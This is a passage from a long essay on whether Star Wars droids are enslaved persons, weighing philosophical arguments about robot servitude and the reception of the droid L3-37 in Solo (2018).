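Readers who replied to GeekDad gave the most common defence of the owners. One compared droids to a doll that says "I love you" when a child pulls its string, and to an old Halloween record full of screams, where neither the record nor the record player is in agony. A manufacturer would have good reason to give a translator droid an anxious, obliging manner, just as it might give a telephone system a pleasant voice, and customers would grow fond of the droid even though it felt nothing. Lucas made a similar claim when he denied that droids have souls.

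*Robots Should Be Slaves*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, argues that real robots should be servants. She uses "slaves" to mean servants you own rather than people you own, and says a robot can be a servant without being a person. She thinks having servants is good so long as it dehumanises nobody. This is good advice for engineers, since a company that never builds a person can't enslave one. But itSupports Owen Lars only if C-3PO is the kind of machine Bryson wants people to build, and nearly everything C-3PO does on screen suggests he isn't.

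Droids respond to what is happening to them, even when there is no customer to charm, whereas a record plays the same scream to everybody. C-3PO and R2-D2 quarrel in an empty desert, and GeekDad asks why anyone would bother to program that. A sceptic could answer that they are running the same routines with each other that they would run with people. That is possible, but then it's hard to see what a droid could do that would count as evidence against this view.

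Last says, correctly, that C-3PO would easily pass the Turing test, but Davies (2015), in *Droids, Minds, and Why We Care*, points out that passing it doesn't show whether a droid is conscious. The best-known argument for caution is the American philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" (1980). Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with a rule book that tells him which symbols to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing, and Searle held that the same is true of a computer running a program.

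Dan Burkett, who wrote the chapter on droid minds in the same 2015 collection as Okapal, renamed Searle's Chinese Room the "Bocce Room", because Owen asks C-3PO if he speaks Bocce. Ceravolo and colleagues report that Burkett turns the argument against Searle by stressing how similarly humans and machines learn and use language. If C-3PO's fluency is no evidence of understanding, then a neighbour's isn't either. This is a fair point about double standards, but it doesn't quite put C-3PO on a level with the neighbour, who also has a brain like one's own. It also concerns understanding, while the critics most need to show that droids can suffer.

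Nobody in the films can be sure, then, whether it is wrong to make droids serve, but owners gain a great deal if they wrongly decide that it isn't. The American philosopher Steve Petersen defends robot servants, but he raises this problem in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007). He writes that decent, intelligent people once believed they had good reasons for keeping human slaves, and that anyone with a strong motive for making robots work should correct for that bias by leaving a wide margin for error. Owen leaves no such margin because he needs to get the harvest in.

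### Does a machine without a will need a bolt?

Last argues that droids do more than follow their programs. If they didn't, he says, no one would need restraining bolts, and EV-9D9 would have no use for a torture chamber. She tells R2-D2 that he will soon learn some respect, but if droids only followed their programs, an owner could program respect into them.

The restraining bolt is the weaker half of Last's argument. Speculative Faith's *Pretense or Reality*, a direct answer to Last, suggests that a bolt may only keep a stolen droid from following its programming back to its old owner. That fits R2-D2 well, since he leaves to finish Princess Leia's errand once his bolt is off. People also fence in robot lawnmowers without believing they have a will. The bolt proves only that a droid can have goals its present owner doesn't share, which is less than Last wants to show, although R2-D2 does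 pursue his goals with a cunning that robot lawnmowers lack.

The torture chamber is harder to explain away. One of GeekDad's readers asked whether Jabba simply had odd taste and liked a room where unfeeling droids act out the torture of other unfeeling droids. Defenders of droid ownership could answer that EV-9D9 is malfunctioning, since Lucasfilm attributes her cruelty to a quirk in her programming, but that doesn't explain why her victims scream. They could also answer that the hot irons are a crude kind of training that makes a droid less likely to disobey again. But Petersen suspects that serious moral consideration starts with this sort of learning, because a creature that learns has to compare how it wants things to be with how they are. By that reasoning, a droid that learns to obey from being burned already wants to avoid something.

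Another, more mundane explanation is that the filmmakers needed the restraining bolt and the torture chamber for the story, so neither scene is evidence of how droids work. The bolt keeps R2-D2 on the farm until the plot requires him to leave, and the torture chamber makes Jabba's palace frightening.

### Built to want it

Petersen offers a more interesting defence. He grants that robots might be persons and that enslaving a person is wrong, but argues that it can be permissible to build a person who wants, from the beginning, to do work that humans find unpleasant. He lists C-3PO and R2-D2 among the pop-culture servants that make the question natural to ask.

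Petersen starts with retrievers, which love fetching because breeders made them that way. He argues that stopping a retriever from fetching would be less kind than throwing the stick. If the dog became as intelligent as a person and still loved fetching, he sees no reason why throwing the stick should become wrong. He then imagines a robot that finds clean laundry as rewarding as people find sex and comes to the door hoping to do laundry.

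Most people object that if we may build robots to love laundry, we may also breed human beings to love it, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Petersen shares their disgust but has trouble finding a theory that explains it and also covers robots. Kant tells us to respect a person's own ends, and laundry is one of this robot's ends. Aristotle could say that engineering takes human beings away from their natural function, but a robot has no function until its maker gives it one. A utilitarian might complain that a life of laundry is poor compared with a life of friendship and philosophy, which is an excellent reason not to turn a philosopher into a launderer. But a builder who starts from scratch is choosing between making a contented launderer and making nobody, so no one loses a better life.

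Petersen doubts that adding a contented creature makes the world worse, because then every newborn dolphin would make it worse too. He admits that this view leads towards what the English philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. He says he has no solution to this problem.

C-3PO closely resembles Petersen's laundry robot. Anakin built him to help Shmi, so nobody had to force a free C-3PO to become a butler. He enjoys etiquette and is miserable when he has no one to serve. If every droid were like him and the owners merely employed them, the charge of slavery would be weak.

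Petersen's conditions rule out most of what owners in *Star Wars* do to droids beyond employing them. He calls it plainly wrong to rewrite an existing person's desires into servile ones that the person would have rejected, which covers Jabba's reprogramming of 4-LOM in Legends and Windu's offer to the battle droids. A memory wipe is somewhat different, because C-3PO's wish to serve survives it, but it still changes him against his will. Petersen is also strongly inclined to think that nobody can own a person, whatever the person is made of. He suggests that families could commission a robot without owning it, much as parents pay an obstetrician, and that the robot would be free to leave. That rule would end the Jawas' trade in droids. Finally, a robot might reason its way out of wanting its work, as priests have reasoned their way to celibacy. Petersen says that forcing it to continue would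 be "robot slavery", and restraining bolts are designed to force droids to continue.

A commenter under Soulskill's post *The Plight of Star Wars Droids*, on the technology site Slashdot, defended the owners differently, arguing that regularly wiped droids never become rational beings whom anyone could enslave. Asher-Perrin's comparison with a concussion is the natural reply. Owners cannot excuse themselves by citing a lack of rationality that their own wiping causes, just as someone who drugged a child every year to keep him from growing up could not use the child's immaturity as a defense.

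Adam Bales, in *Against Willing Servitude*, rejects even the case that Petersen allows. Bales argues that designing an AI to serve impairs its autonomy, even if it takes joy in serving. He extends the argument to machines designed to do good, because he sees something wrong in creating beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". C-3PO partly supports his view, since he has firm opinions on other matters but none on whether he should have a master. Petersen would answer that human beings didn't choose their basic desires either and find them just as hard to give up. But somebody designed protocol droids to be deferential for their own convenience, and human hunger has no such origin. The hardest question in the dispute is whether that difference wrongs C-3PO, who would not exist with other desires, and neither philosopher's answer is obviously right.

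### Kind owners and fairy tales

A film-goer's most natural defence is that the heroes are good to their droids. Storytellers often show a character's worth by how he treats people who can't hit back. Luke mends his droids and Jabba has his pulled apart, so the audience knows whom to trust. It also isn't obvious what else Luke should have done in the 1977 film. Jawas would probably recapture a masterless droid on Tatooine by evening, so belonging to Luke is about the safest position available.

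If all this is true, it shows that Luke is a kind slaveholder. The Patriot Post (2016) observes that the Romans celebrated loyal slaves, and counts R2-D2 as one. Stories about good masters and devoted slaves flourished in societies that did not intend to free anyone. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that the slave of a gentle master is still unfree, because the gentleness lasts only as long as the master pleases. C-3PO learns this in Jabba's throne room, when Luke's hologram gives him away. Pop Culture Detective likewise complains that the heroes in general are nicer to droids than the villains are but take no interest in droids' autonomy.

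The appeal to kindness also contradicts the claim that droids feel nothing, because nobody earns moral credit for being gentle with a toaster. If Luke's manners toward C-3PO are a sign of his goodness, then C-3PO is someone who can be hurt, and the defender has conceded the point the critics rely on most.

Some viewers would refuse to debate this at all. One GeekDad reader called *Star Wars* a fantasy with science-fiction trappings, and another protested in capitals that it is a movie. Their objection is a serious one, because fairy tales are full of talking animals and enchanted furniture whose legal status nobody examines, and people can cheer for Princess Leia without supporting hereditary monarchy. Lucas based his droids on a pair of comic peasants, and it may be a mistake to read the conventions of servant comedy as a proposal for how society should work.

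Pop Culture Detective answers that stories about robots are mostly about people whom others treat as disposable, and have rarely been about the legal rights of future machines. A writer who uses the auction, the restraining bolt and the cantina's ban on droids therefore also brings in the history behind them. Pop Culture Detective also argues that taking race out of slavery turns it into a backdrop that audiences can enjoy without discomfort. Lucas himself made the fairy tale less innocent in *The Phantom Menace*, where he asks viewers to be indignant that a boy is somebody's property, so he can hardly object when they apply the same judgement to the droid the boy is building.

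The critics haven't shown that any of this does harm. Neither Last nor Pop Culture Detective offers evidence that watching Luke buy a droid makes anyone more tolerant of slavery, and millions of people saw the films as children without drawing that moral. The accusation is stronger as a criticism of the storytelling. Petersen observes in a later essay, *Designing People to Serve*, that robot fiction almost always combines the fantasy of having intelligent servants with guilt about it. *Star Wars* has plenty of the fantasy, but its films expressed little of the guilt until 2018.

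### Why audiences miss it

Somin explains this by building on Sofge's comparison with the house-elves in J. K. Rowling's *Harry Potter* novels, small magical servants who belong to wizard families and do their housework unpaid. Hermione Granger, one of the three heroes, sees that this is unjust, and most readers sympathise with her. Somin thinks the elves get more sympathy than droids because they are more obviously like human beings. He supposes that people don't see something artificial as a candidate for human rights, even when it is clearly intelligent and afraid. As further evidence, he cites two artificial characters who look very much like men and whose authors do make a case for their rights, the android Data in *Star Trek* and Isaac Asimov's robot detective R. Daneel Olivaw.

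Physical likeness can't be the whole explanation. House-elves have bat-like ears and eyes the size of tennis balls, while C-3PO has a man's outline and a butler's voice. Audiences adore R2-D2 even though he looks like a dustbin. Jern's article in Nautilus points to a subtler factor, the way a droid moves. K-2SO, a reprogrammed Imperial droid who joins the heroes of *Rogue One*, slouches and waves his arms, while other droids of the same model march stiffly for the Empire. Viewers more readily see a mind in him than in the others. Jern also cites a 2007 survey of more than 2,000 people, led by the psychologist Heather Gray, which suggests that people judge minds partly by whether they can plan and partly by whether they can feel. Filmmakers can make a droid seem more or less able to feel by changing how it moves.

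The comparison with Harry Potter suggests another reason, which Somin mentions but doesn't develop. In Rowling's books, Hermione points out the injustice. Rowling treats her campaign partly as a joke. Hermione's friends find it tiresome, few of her schoolmates want the badges, and most of the elves are insulted by the offer of freedom. But she keeps raising it, so readers have to decide whether she is right. Viewers of *Star Wars* could watch Luke, Leia and Han, all decent people, through three films without thinking there was anything to decide. No character in the live-action films made Hermione's complaint on behalf of droids until L3-37.

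## L3-37 in Solo, 2018: the droid who asks for equal rights

### How the filmmakers made her

L3-37 grew out of the scene in the 1977 film where a bartender turns away C-3PO and R2-D2. Lawrence Kasdan, who co-wrote two films of the original trilogy, and his son Jonathan wrote *Solo*, which follows Han Solo as a young man. Its first directors were Phil Lord and Christopher Miller, who had made *The Lego Movie*. In notes that Jonathan Kasdan posted on Twitter in September 2018, reprinted in SlashFilm's *'Solo' Facts Revealed By Co-Writer Jonathan Kasdan*, he recalls that the four of them thought up L3 in conversation. They started from Miller's remark that it was funny for the bartender to object to C-3PO, because droids seem to be "the least rambunctious folk in the galaxy". They then invented a droid whom a bartender might have had some reason to keep out. Kasdan doesn't mention whatever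 Lucas had in mind for droid rights in the early 2000s.

They also wanted L3 to change how people saw the older films. In a remark quoted in Wookieepedia's *L3-37*, Kasdan says they thought of the *Millennium Falcon* as a character with a long past, and that L3 becomes the "prickly, sarcastic part" of its personality. In an early version of the story, L3 had instead built the ship's navigation computer into her own body, and Lando acquired the two together.

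Phoebe Waller-Bridge, the English writer and star of the television comedy *Fleabag*, had never seen a *Star Wars* film when she auditioned. In Rural Mom's *SOLO* (2018), she says this helped because she had no fixed idea of what a droid should be. On set she wore a green leotard with L3's head, chest plate, arms and legs attached, fitted to a scan of her body so that she could bend every joint. When she tried a more mechanical voice and manner, she was told to "be more natural". C-3PO is funny partly because he is stiff, as Bergson's theory would predict. L3 moves as loosely as anyone else in the film, so most of her comedy has to come from what she says.

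Waller-Bridge gave the script full credit for L3's humour and heart. But the writers said at the film's press conference in May 2018 that she had contributed to the character's personality and lines, including a retort about equal rights. She told Crafty Chica (2018) that the actors played with ideas and, if anything good came out, they shot a take of it.

Lucasfilm dismissed Lord and Miller in June 2017, with only weeks of shooting left, and hired Ron Howard. Jaworski, in *‘Solo’ screenwriter shares behind-the-scenes tidbits about filming the movie*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Howard reshot about 70 per cent of the film. Kasdan credits Lord and Miller with several scenes but doesn't say who shot what, so most of L3's jokes are hard to attribute to a particular director. He told Josh Rottenberg, in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Solo: A Star Wars Story’ writers Lawrence and Jonathan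 Kasdan*, that Lord and Miller never meant to make an out-and-out comedy, and that the film's "sound" came from them, Howard and the two writers together. But Howard added L3's first opponent and cast his brother Clint in the part. In the Los Angeles Times' *At the ‘Solo: A Star Wars Story’ news conference* (2018), he recalls a conversation about how L3 "needed somebody to be pissed off at".

According to Romper's *Who Voices L3-37 In ‘Solo’*, the film's makers wanted a completely different kind of droid and "definitely wanted it to be a female". The films had already featured two female droids, the torturer EV-9D9 and the waitress in Dex's diner. None of the makers described L3 as a parody of an activist. Waller-Bridge told Rural Mom that L3 was "like a social justice warrior", which many people in 2018 used as an insult but she meant as praise. She also told The Positive Mom that she didn't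 think L3 had ever met another human who treated her as an equal, as Lando does.

L3's history as a droid who built herself comes from the publicity and the books. The Playlist's *What Makes L3-37 The Secret Weapon Of ‘Solo’* (2018) points out that the film doesn't imply it. In the novelisation, she tells the story herself. Her first owner cleaned her sensors, forgot to put her restraining bolt back on and went to bed, leaving her alone in a workshop full of spare parts. She gave herself two legs and a larger memory, then downloaded every court case she could find about droid freedom. Without this history, a cinema audience has to judge her by what she shouts and how the people around her respond.

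### The fighting pit and the memory wipe

Han has joined a gang, led by the thief Tobias Beckett, that owes a crime lord a cargo of fuel. The gang plans to steal the fuel from the mines of Kessel, the place C-3PO dreads early in the 1977 film. They need a fast ship, so Qi'ra, Han's former sweetheart, who now works for the crime lord, takes them to a gambling lodge to hire Lando. Lando then goes to collect his co-pilot.

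L3 rattles the bars of a cage where droids fight to entertain a crowd. She tries to reason with one of the fighters and shouts, "We are sentient!" Either sense of "sentient" would fit a droid under attack. The man who runs the fights threatens to flip her switch. She wishes him luck finding it and grabs him by the face.

"Let go of the mean man's face," Lando tells L3, like a parent collecting a toddler. She obeys, complaining that they "don't even serve our kind here", which recalls Miller's bartender. The laugh comes from Lando's tone, which makes a political protest sound like bad behaviour at a party. The cage owner is plainly unpleasant and nobody defends him, but nobody stops the fights either, and the crew leaves without discussing them.

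On the way to the ship, Lando and L3 argue about the job, which he accepted without consulting her. Han, who badly wants to fly the *Falcon*, offers to take her place, but Lando says she is definitely going. In the dialogue reproduced in MovieQuotesandMore's *Solo*, L3 asks whether that is because he is her "organic overlord", and he answers that it is because he is her captain. He then confides to Han that he would have her memory wiped if she didn't have "the best damn navigational database in the galaxy". When he adds, loudly enough for her to hear, that she could use a fresh coat of paint, she warns him not to press that button.

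The scene plays like a quarrel between an old married couple in front of an embarrassed guest. "Organic overlord" is absurdly grand for Lando, a vain gambler who can hardly get his co-pilot to the ship. Fandom's *10 Funniest Lines From ‘Solo’* includes one of L3's retorts. Yet Lando's reply assumes the power she accuses him of having, because only an owner could go beyond dismissing a co-pilot and have her mind erased. His reason for wanting to do so is the usual one among owners in the tie-in fiction, and only her usefulness stops him.

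In later books, this joke backfires on Lando. In one of them, which Wookieepedia cites, L3 navigates so well partly because nobody has ever wiped her, so a wipe would have removed some of the skill he values. In the novel *Lando's Luck*, he jokes about fitting her with a restraining bolt, and she refuses to fly for a week, leaving them both stranded on Tatooine. Later in *Solo*, Lando is heartbroken when L3 dies, which suggests that he would never have gone through with a wipe, but the crew's next concern is her database.

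### "Equal rights?"

*L3-37 and the Droid Rights Charade*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, describes Lando getting up to leave the cockpit during the flight and asking L3 if she needs anything. "Equal rights?" she says. He pauses, rolls his eyes and walks out.

Most of the humour comes from L3's answer being so much bigger than the question. Lando is offering a small courtesy, which people might answer by asking for a drink, and she asks for equal rights, which he can't just go and get. Her timing also helps, as she doesn't make a speech and seems to know how he will react. Unlike C-3PO, who is rarely in on the jokes about him, L3 makes this one herself. Lando's eye-roll shows that he has heard it many times before.

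Viewers can laugh at L3 for bringing her cause into everything, or at Lando because he has no answer. The line is funny either way, which may be why people remember it. The exchange ends on a shot of Lando's face, and his exasperation is easy to share, but he doesn't dispute what she says. Neither he nor anyone else in *Solo* gives a reason why droids shouldn't have equal rights.

L3 is complaining about a real problem. On Kessel, the crew soon finds droids working under restraining bolts for a crime syndicate. Some of these droids get out of their bolts, but no character grants L3 or any other droid any rights.

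### "We're just not compatible"

L3 then talks with Qi'ra in the cockpit. She has noticed that Han is in love with Qi'ra and asks what Qi'ra is going to do about it, since Qi'ra has her crime syndicate's brand on her wrist. Qi'ra is not free to leave her employer, and Reactor compares her to a droid held in place by a restraining bolt. Neither character makes that comparison, and L3 talks instead about having the same trouble with Lando, who is in love with her. She doesn't return his feelings. "We're just not compatible," she explains.

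Qi'ra tries not to laugh as she asks how a romance between L3 and Lando would work, and L3 assures her that it works. Hidden Remote's *The best relationship in Solo* (2018) reports that the cinema audience laughed too. The joke is unrelated to L3's politics. The film invites viewers to find her vain for being certain that Lando, one of the galaxy's great charmers, is pining for her, and to picture the practical difficulties. L3 uses the word "compatible" seriously, though it can describe computer parts as well as couples. Qi'ra is the only witness, and her struggle to keep a straight face encourages the audience to laugh. Viewers also have another reason to doubt L3, because they have heard Lando say he would like her memory wiped.

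Events on Kessel support L3's claim that Lando loves her. When guards shoot her, he runs into the gunfire to reach her, then holds what is left of her and weeps. If Qi'ra thought L3 was deluded about his love, she was wrong. It remains unclear whether he loves L3 in the way she meant. Donald Glover, who plays Lando, encouraged the view that he does in an interview quoted by Hidden Remote, asking, "how can you not be pansexual in space?" But grief for a flying partner would look much the same.

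### The revolt on Kessel

The crew gets into the mine by pretending to be slave traders. Qi'ra offers to trade Han and his new friend Chewbacca, a Wookiee, for spice. While Han and Chewbacca go below for the fuel, Beckett and L3 take over the control room.

A small astromech wearing a restraining bolt gets in L3's way. "Barbaric," she mutters, and pulls the bolt off. "Congratulations, you're liberated. Scoot." The droid beeps at her, apparently asking what to do next. She says she doesn't know, then adds, "Free your brothers or sisters or something. Just give me some space."

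The droid does as she suggests and frees the other droids in the control room one by one, according to Lucasfilm's *Solo* story gallery. One of them then presses a button that unlocks the shackles of every slave in the mine. TV Tropes, a website that catalogues plot devices, adds that the freed droids began smashing the consoles, and lists the scene under a heading for artificial intelligences that go wrong. When Lando asks L3 what she has done, she tells him that she has found her true purpose and is so glad they took this job.

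The joke in the control room is that L3, after all her loud demands for droid freedom, frees her first droid on screen mainly to get it out of her way, and the droid then has no idea what to do with its freedom. Mari Wolf's striking androids were just as lost in 1952, but they never found a use for their freedom, while the droids on Kessel find one within seconds. Unlike IG-88 and HK-01 in Legends, L3 doesn't reprogram anyone. She removes a restraining bolt, makes a vague suggestion and lets the droid decide what to do.

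### Chewbacca's choice

Far below, Chewbacca sees guards beating Wookiees in chains. The writers set this up much earlier, in a campfire scene where Han translates for him. The Empire had enslaved the Wookiees and taken them from their home planet, and Chewbacca was looking for his tribe or his family (Han wasn't sure of the word). Now he has to choose between helping the captives and helping Han carry the fuel, and he leaves Han to go and fight.

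Chewbacca and L3 both have their motives before the crew lands. L3 talks about droids in nearly every scene she has, so the audience knows far more about her cause than about his. But at the decisive moment, only Chewbacca makes a deliberate choice, knowing what he is giving up. L3 starts a revolution by brushing somebody off, and commits herself to it once she sees it succeeding.

The filmmakers also handle the two moments differently. They pause the action for Chewbacca and show, without jokes, the chained Wookiees, his distress, and then Han's reluctant acceptance that he has to go. L3's removal of the bolt takes a few lines, all of them comic, and the droid that unlocks the shackles is unnamed in the film and appears only briefly. After that, the film cuts between the control room and the mine, and John Powell's music joins the two into one action sequence. We see the Wookiees' faces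 and their embraces, while the droids appear mostly as part of the commotion.

The droids' revolt achieves more than Chewbacca's. He can fight a few guards, but a droid at a console unlocks everyone's shackles, including the Wookiees'. The organic prisoners owe their freedom to machines that had been free for perhaps a minute themselves, and nobody stops to thank them. Both revolts also help the thieves, because the guards are too busy to protect the fuel. Chewbacca returns to Han with another Wookiee, Sagwa, and they carry the fuel out together.

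Lord and Miller wanted to add a beast of burden that would also slip its restraints during the revolt. Kasdan's notes describe this "wapota" as an elephant-like creature with a huge drill strapped over its face, which was to chase Han and the two Wookiees very slowly through the tunnels. The production cut it before filming to save money.

*Solo* leaves most of the freed slaves behind on Kessel and doesn't show what becomes of the droids. Chewbacca leaves with Han as his partner. A reference book for *The Rise of Skywalker* describes one of the droids, a protocol droid called AL1-L3 who was inspired by L3's independence. Decades later, AL1-L3 joins the fleet that Lando and Chewbacca raise for the last battle of the sequels.

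### Her death and the *Falcon*

L3 comes out onto the landing pad with her fist in the air, shouting "Rebellion!" One of the guards firing from the rocks above hits her. Lando runs to her and tries to drag her to the ship, but her body comes apart. He is wounded and escapes with only her upper half. On board, he holds her in his lap as her systems fail. Minutes earlier she told him how glad she was that they had taken the job, and now he wishes he never had. The scene has no jokes. She says a few words to him and goes silent, with more than half an hour of the story left.

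The mourning is short because Imperial fighters are chasing them. Han wants to escape through a storm of gas and debris that no pilot could cross without excellent charts. He remembers what Lando said about L3's database and suggests connecting the neural core that holds it to the ship's computer. Qi'ra asks whether they could do that, and Lando says, "Theoretically." He takes the core out of L3's head, and Qi'ra plugs it in. Nobody can ask L3, because she is offline. The charts appear and Han flies the route, boasting about his speed for the rest of his life.

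Lucasfilm's biography, *L3-37*, gently describes the upload as allowing her "to live on in a new form". How much of her lives on is unclear. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *Let’s Talk About SOLO’s Darkest, Most Disturbing Twist* (2018) allows that the ship may have received only her navigation routines, but Lando talks as though she is now part of it and making decisions there. Critics were soon arguing about what that would mean for her. The idea also gave new meaning to C-3PO's remark in *The Empire Strikes Back* that the *Falcon* speaks "the most peculiar dialect". After *Solo* came out, the official *Star Wars* Twitter account confirmed that he had been talking to L3.

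In the last scene, Han finds Lando at another card table and challenges him to a rematch for the ship. Lando remarks that Han really has it bad for the *Falcon*. Han replies, "It's mutual, trust me. She belongs with me," and goes on to win the game.

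## Whether Solo laughs at L3-37's cause

### A revolutionary or a punchline

Critics who found *Solo* mediocre in May 2018 often still praised L3-37. The Los Angeles Review of Books quotes reviewers who called her "incandescent" and a "revolutionary queen". Other critics thought the filmmakers gave her a complaint about droid servitude mainly so audiences could laugh at it.

Spencer Kornhaber admired L3 in *The Atlantic*, calling her the soul of *Solo*. In his opening paragraphs, which KOLUMN Magazine reprinted, he calls it an awkward fact that many droids seem as self-aware as any human and yet, if they resent their second-class status, "we don't hear about it". L3 voices that resentment. Kornhaber admits that "Star Wars' first woke bot" might sound like a gimmick for a 2018 blockbuster, but he thinks she has fascinating implications for the franchise and for popular culture. The Playlist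 was more impressed by her partnership with Lando. Earlier droids bicker and fuss but remain subservient, whereas L3 built herself and could leave Lando at any time, which the site found "downright revolutionary".

The political scientist Seth Masket, writing in *Vox*, and the feminist media critic Anita Sarkeesian were among those who thought the filmmakers were mocking activists. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay compares L3's presence in the film to a selfie in a T-shirt that reads "FEMINIST", because shouting about droid rights tells nobody what those rights are. It likens Lando's remark about wiping her memory to the old joke about a man who would get rid of a nagging woman if she weren't so useful. It also objects to reviewers praising her as "feisty" and for her "sass", because people use these words to make an angry woman sound manageable. SlashFilm's *The Women Of 'Solo'* likewise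 complains that nobody in the film takes L3's anger seriously. At times its writer felt that the script was agreeing with online trolls that women who protest are robots repeating what the media have programmed into them.

The complaint about the word "feisty" is a criticism of the reviewers. The complaint about the nagging-woman stereotype is a fairer criticism of the film, because Lando and L3 bicker like a sitcom couple, and in that kind of comedy the wife's grievances are usually part of the joke.

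A third group of viewers thought the filmmakers were teasing L3 but saw no harm in it, since people can be pompous about a perfectly good cause. In Monty Python's *Life of Brian* (1979), the rebels of occupied Judea learn that the Romans are about to crucify a comrade, and they respond by debating a motion. Nobody takes this as a defence of the Romans. L3 doesn't fit the type very well, though, because she grabs the cage owner by the face and makes some of the jokes herself. In Reactor's *I Wish Solo's Female Characters Could Find Better Escape Routes* (2018), Natalie Zutter does find L3's campaign "all talk and no results" until she reaches Kessel. But Zutter partly blames memory wipes, which aren't L3's fault and will make the droids forget her speeches.

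Some viewers were torn. Alan Jern, in Nautilus' *The Intelligent Life of Droids*, was thrilled to hear a character say what he had thought for years, and mildly annoyed that it had taken so long. In Hypable's *Do droids deserve emancipation?* (2018), the writer understood that L3's lines about equal rights were meant playfully but found them all uncomfortable, because if she is right, the complacency of the humans around her is appalling. Jonathan Kasdan was interested to see how "divisive" L3 had been. In the notes reprinted by SlashFilm, he recommends Kornhaber's article and one by Kate Gardner in *The Mary Sue* for differing views, without saying which he agrees with.

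### Who is wrong, who pays, and what happens after the laugh

A joke about a campaigner can be aimed at her cause, her manner or the people who won't listen to her. To tell which, it helps to ask who turns out to be wrong, who is humiliated or harmed, and whether her claim still matters to the story after the joke. The Imperial officer who lets the escape pod go in the 1977 film is plainly a target, because he is wrong, the Empire loses the Death Star, and the rest of the plot depends on his mistake.

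We can't use these questions to predict how an audience will react. The makers of the American sitcom *All in the Family* meant to ridicule its bigoted hero, Archie Bunker, but the psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach found in a 1974 study that more prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire him. Some viewers of *Solo* surely laughed at droid rights whatever the writers intended, but we can still use the questions to examine what the writers gave them to laugh at.

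At the droid fights, L3 gets the better of the cage owner but loses some dignity when Lando tells her off. The writers then drop the matter. She loses less dignity with the line "Equal rights?" because she is the one making the joke. Pop Culture Detective argues that the audience is supposed to roll its eyes along with Lando and find her activism absurd because it comes from a droid. Lando's expression does invite that reaction, but it doesn't show that L3 is wrong. She acts on her claim to equal rights when she reaches Kessel, although no one ever discusses it.

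L3 is more clearly the target of the joke in the cockpit, when she assures Qi'ra that a romance with Lando "works". Ron Howard took credit for the scene in an interview with *Empire* magazine. According to Travis, in *15 Things We Learned About Solo*, Howard praised Emilia Clarke, who plays Qi'ra, because her reaction to the line was "right there with the audience". He evidently expected viewers to find L3's claim as funny as Qi'ra does. Lando's grief later supports the claim, but the Los Angeles Review of Books essay says that he sheds a tear or two and moves on, which leaves viewers to conclude that a sentimental robot imagined the relationship. That description is harsh, since Lando runs into gunfire to reach her. But even if the story proves L3 right about Lando's feelings, it doesn't prove her right about droid rights, because a person can love a droid and still own it, as Anakin does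 with R2-D2.

The joke about the droid she frees on Kessel turns out better for her cause. The same essay objects that the droid's confusion suggests freed slaves wouldn't know what to do with themselves. Defenders of slavery did make that argument, but in *Solo* the droids refute it almost at once. Zutter calls the result "a beautiful chain reaction", while Looper complains that the writers play the revolt mostly for laughs. Both descriptions are accurate, because the droids are funny and also free everyone in the mine.

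The essay also calls the revolt "a lark", partly because viewers of a prequel know that droid rights will get nowhere. This is a weak argument. Audiences of *Spartacus* (1960) know that the Romans will crush the slaves, but they don't think the filmmakers are laughing at the slaves. A lost cause can be tragic only if someone in the story feels the loss. Lando mourns L3, but after her death neither he nor anyone else in *Solo* mentions her cause.

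The joke about wiping L3's memory looks worst in hindsight. Lando's tears suggest that he didn't mean his threat, but the plot then treats L3 as he described her, as a database worth keeping. The writers could have proved him wrong by letting him hesitate before he removed her core, or by having Qi'ra ask what L3 would have wanted. Birth.Movies.Death. concludes that the film ends up siding with the cage owner, who sees droids as things. No character says so, and the Kessel scenes suggest the opposite, but the criticism fits the last half-hour.

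Individually, most of the jokes are about L3's manner. None shows that her cause is wrong, and the droids she frees make good use of their freedom. Critics of the film have a better case when they object to what the writers do with her after the jokes stop.

### Hermione's badges

Several critics compared L3's cause with Hermione Granger's campaign for the house-elves. Hermione calls her group the Society for the Promotion of Elfish Welfare, or S.P.E.W., and her friend Ron laughs at it, as do most readers. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books argues that Rowling "has set us up". Readers who laugh with Ron already know how elves can suffer, because two books earlier Dobby, an elf with a vicious master, slammed his own fingers in an oven door to punish himself. Rowling later makes Dobby's death one of the saddest scenes in the series. The essay says that *Solo* seems to prepare a similar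 reckoning in the cockpit scene but never delivers it.

The later books offer more support for this reading than the essay mentions. In the fifth, Harry's godfather, Sirius Black, treats his elf, Kreacher, with contempt. Kreacher betrays him, and Sirius dies as a result. The headmaster tells Harry that wizards have made Kreacher what he is. In the last book, Harry is kind to Kreacher, who then leads the school's elves into battle on his side. Ron wants to get the elves out of danger before the fighting starts, and Hermione is so pleased that she kisses him. Rowling returns to Hermione's claim long after the joke and shows that those who mocked it, including Sirius, were wrong.

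L3 comes off better than Hermione in one respect, because the writers of *Solo* made the droids want what she wants for them. Rowling makes Hermione partly wrong about what the elves want. Hermione leaves knitted hats around her common room for them to pick up, because a gift of clothing frees an elf, and most of them are so insulted that they refuse to clean the room, leaving Dobby to do it alone. L3 doesn't ask permission before she pulls off a restraining bolt either, but the droids of Kessel appear delighted.

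The comparison also makes Rowling look a little better than she should. She had seven novels to develop the joke, while *Solo* is a single film, and the *Harry Potter* films left S.P.E.W. out. Rowling considers whether wizards should be kind to elves but leaves most of the elves in service, much as Lucas let Luke be a good master without asking whether he should be a master at all. Just before the epilogue of the last book, with the war won, Harry wonders whether Kreacher might bring him a sandwich.

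### L3 inside the *Falcon*

Many viewers were more upset by what happened to L3 after her death than by the jokes. On the day *Solo* opened in the United States, Birth.Movies.Death. described her as "voiceless and enslaved" inside the *Millennium Falcon*, and pointed out that this fits the earlier films badly. When somebody calls the ship garbage, L3 can hear it. Han and Chewbacca are torturing her into obedience when they take their tools to a ship that won't do what Han wants. In *The Force Awakens*, she has spent years in a junkyard. Zutter added that L3 has become "a piece of property, passed from owner to owner" in card games.

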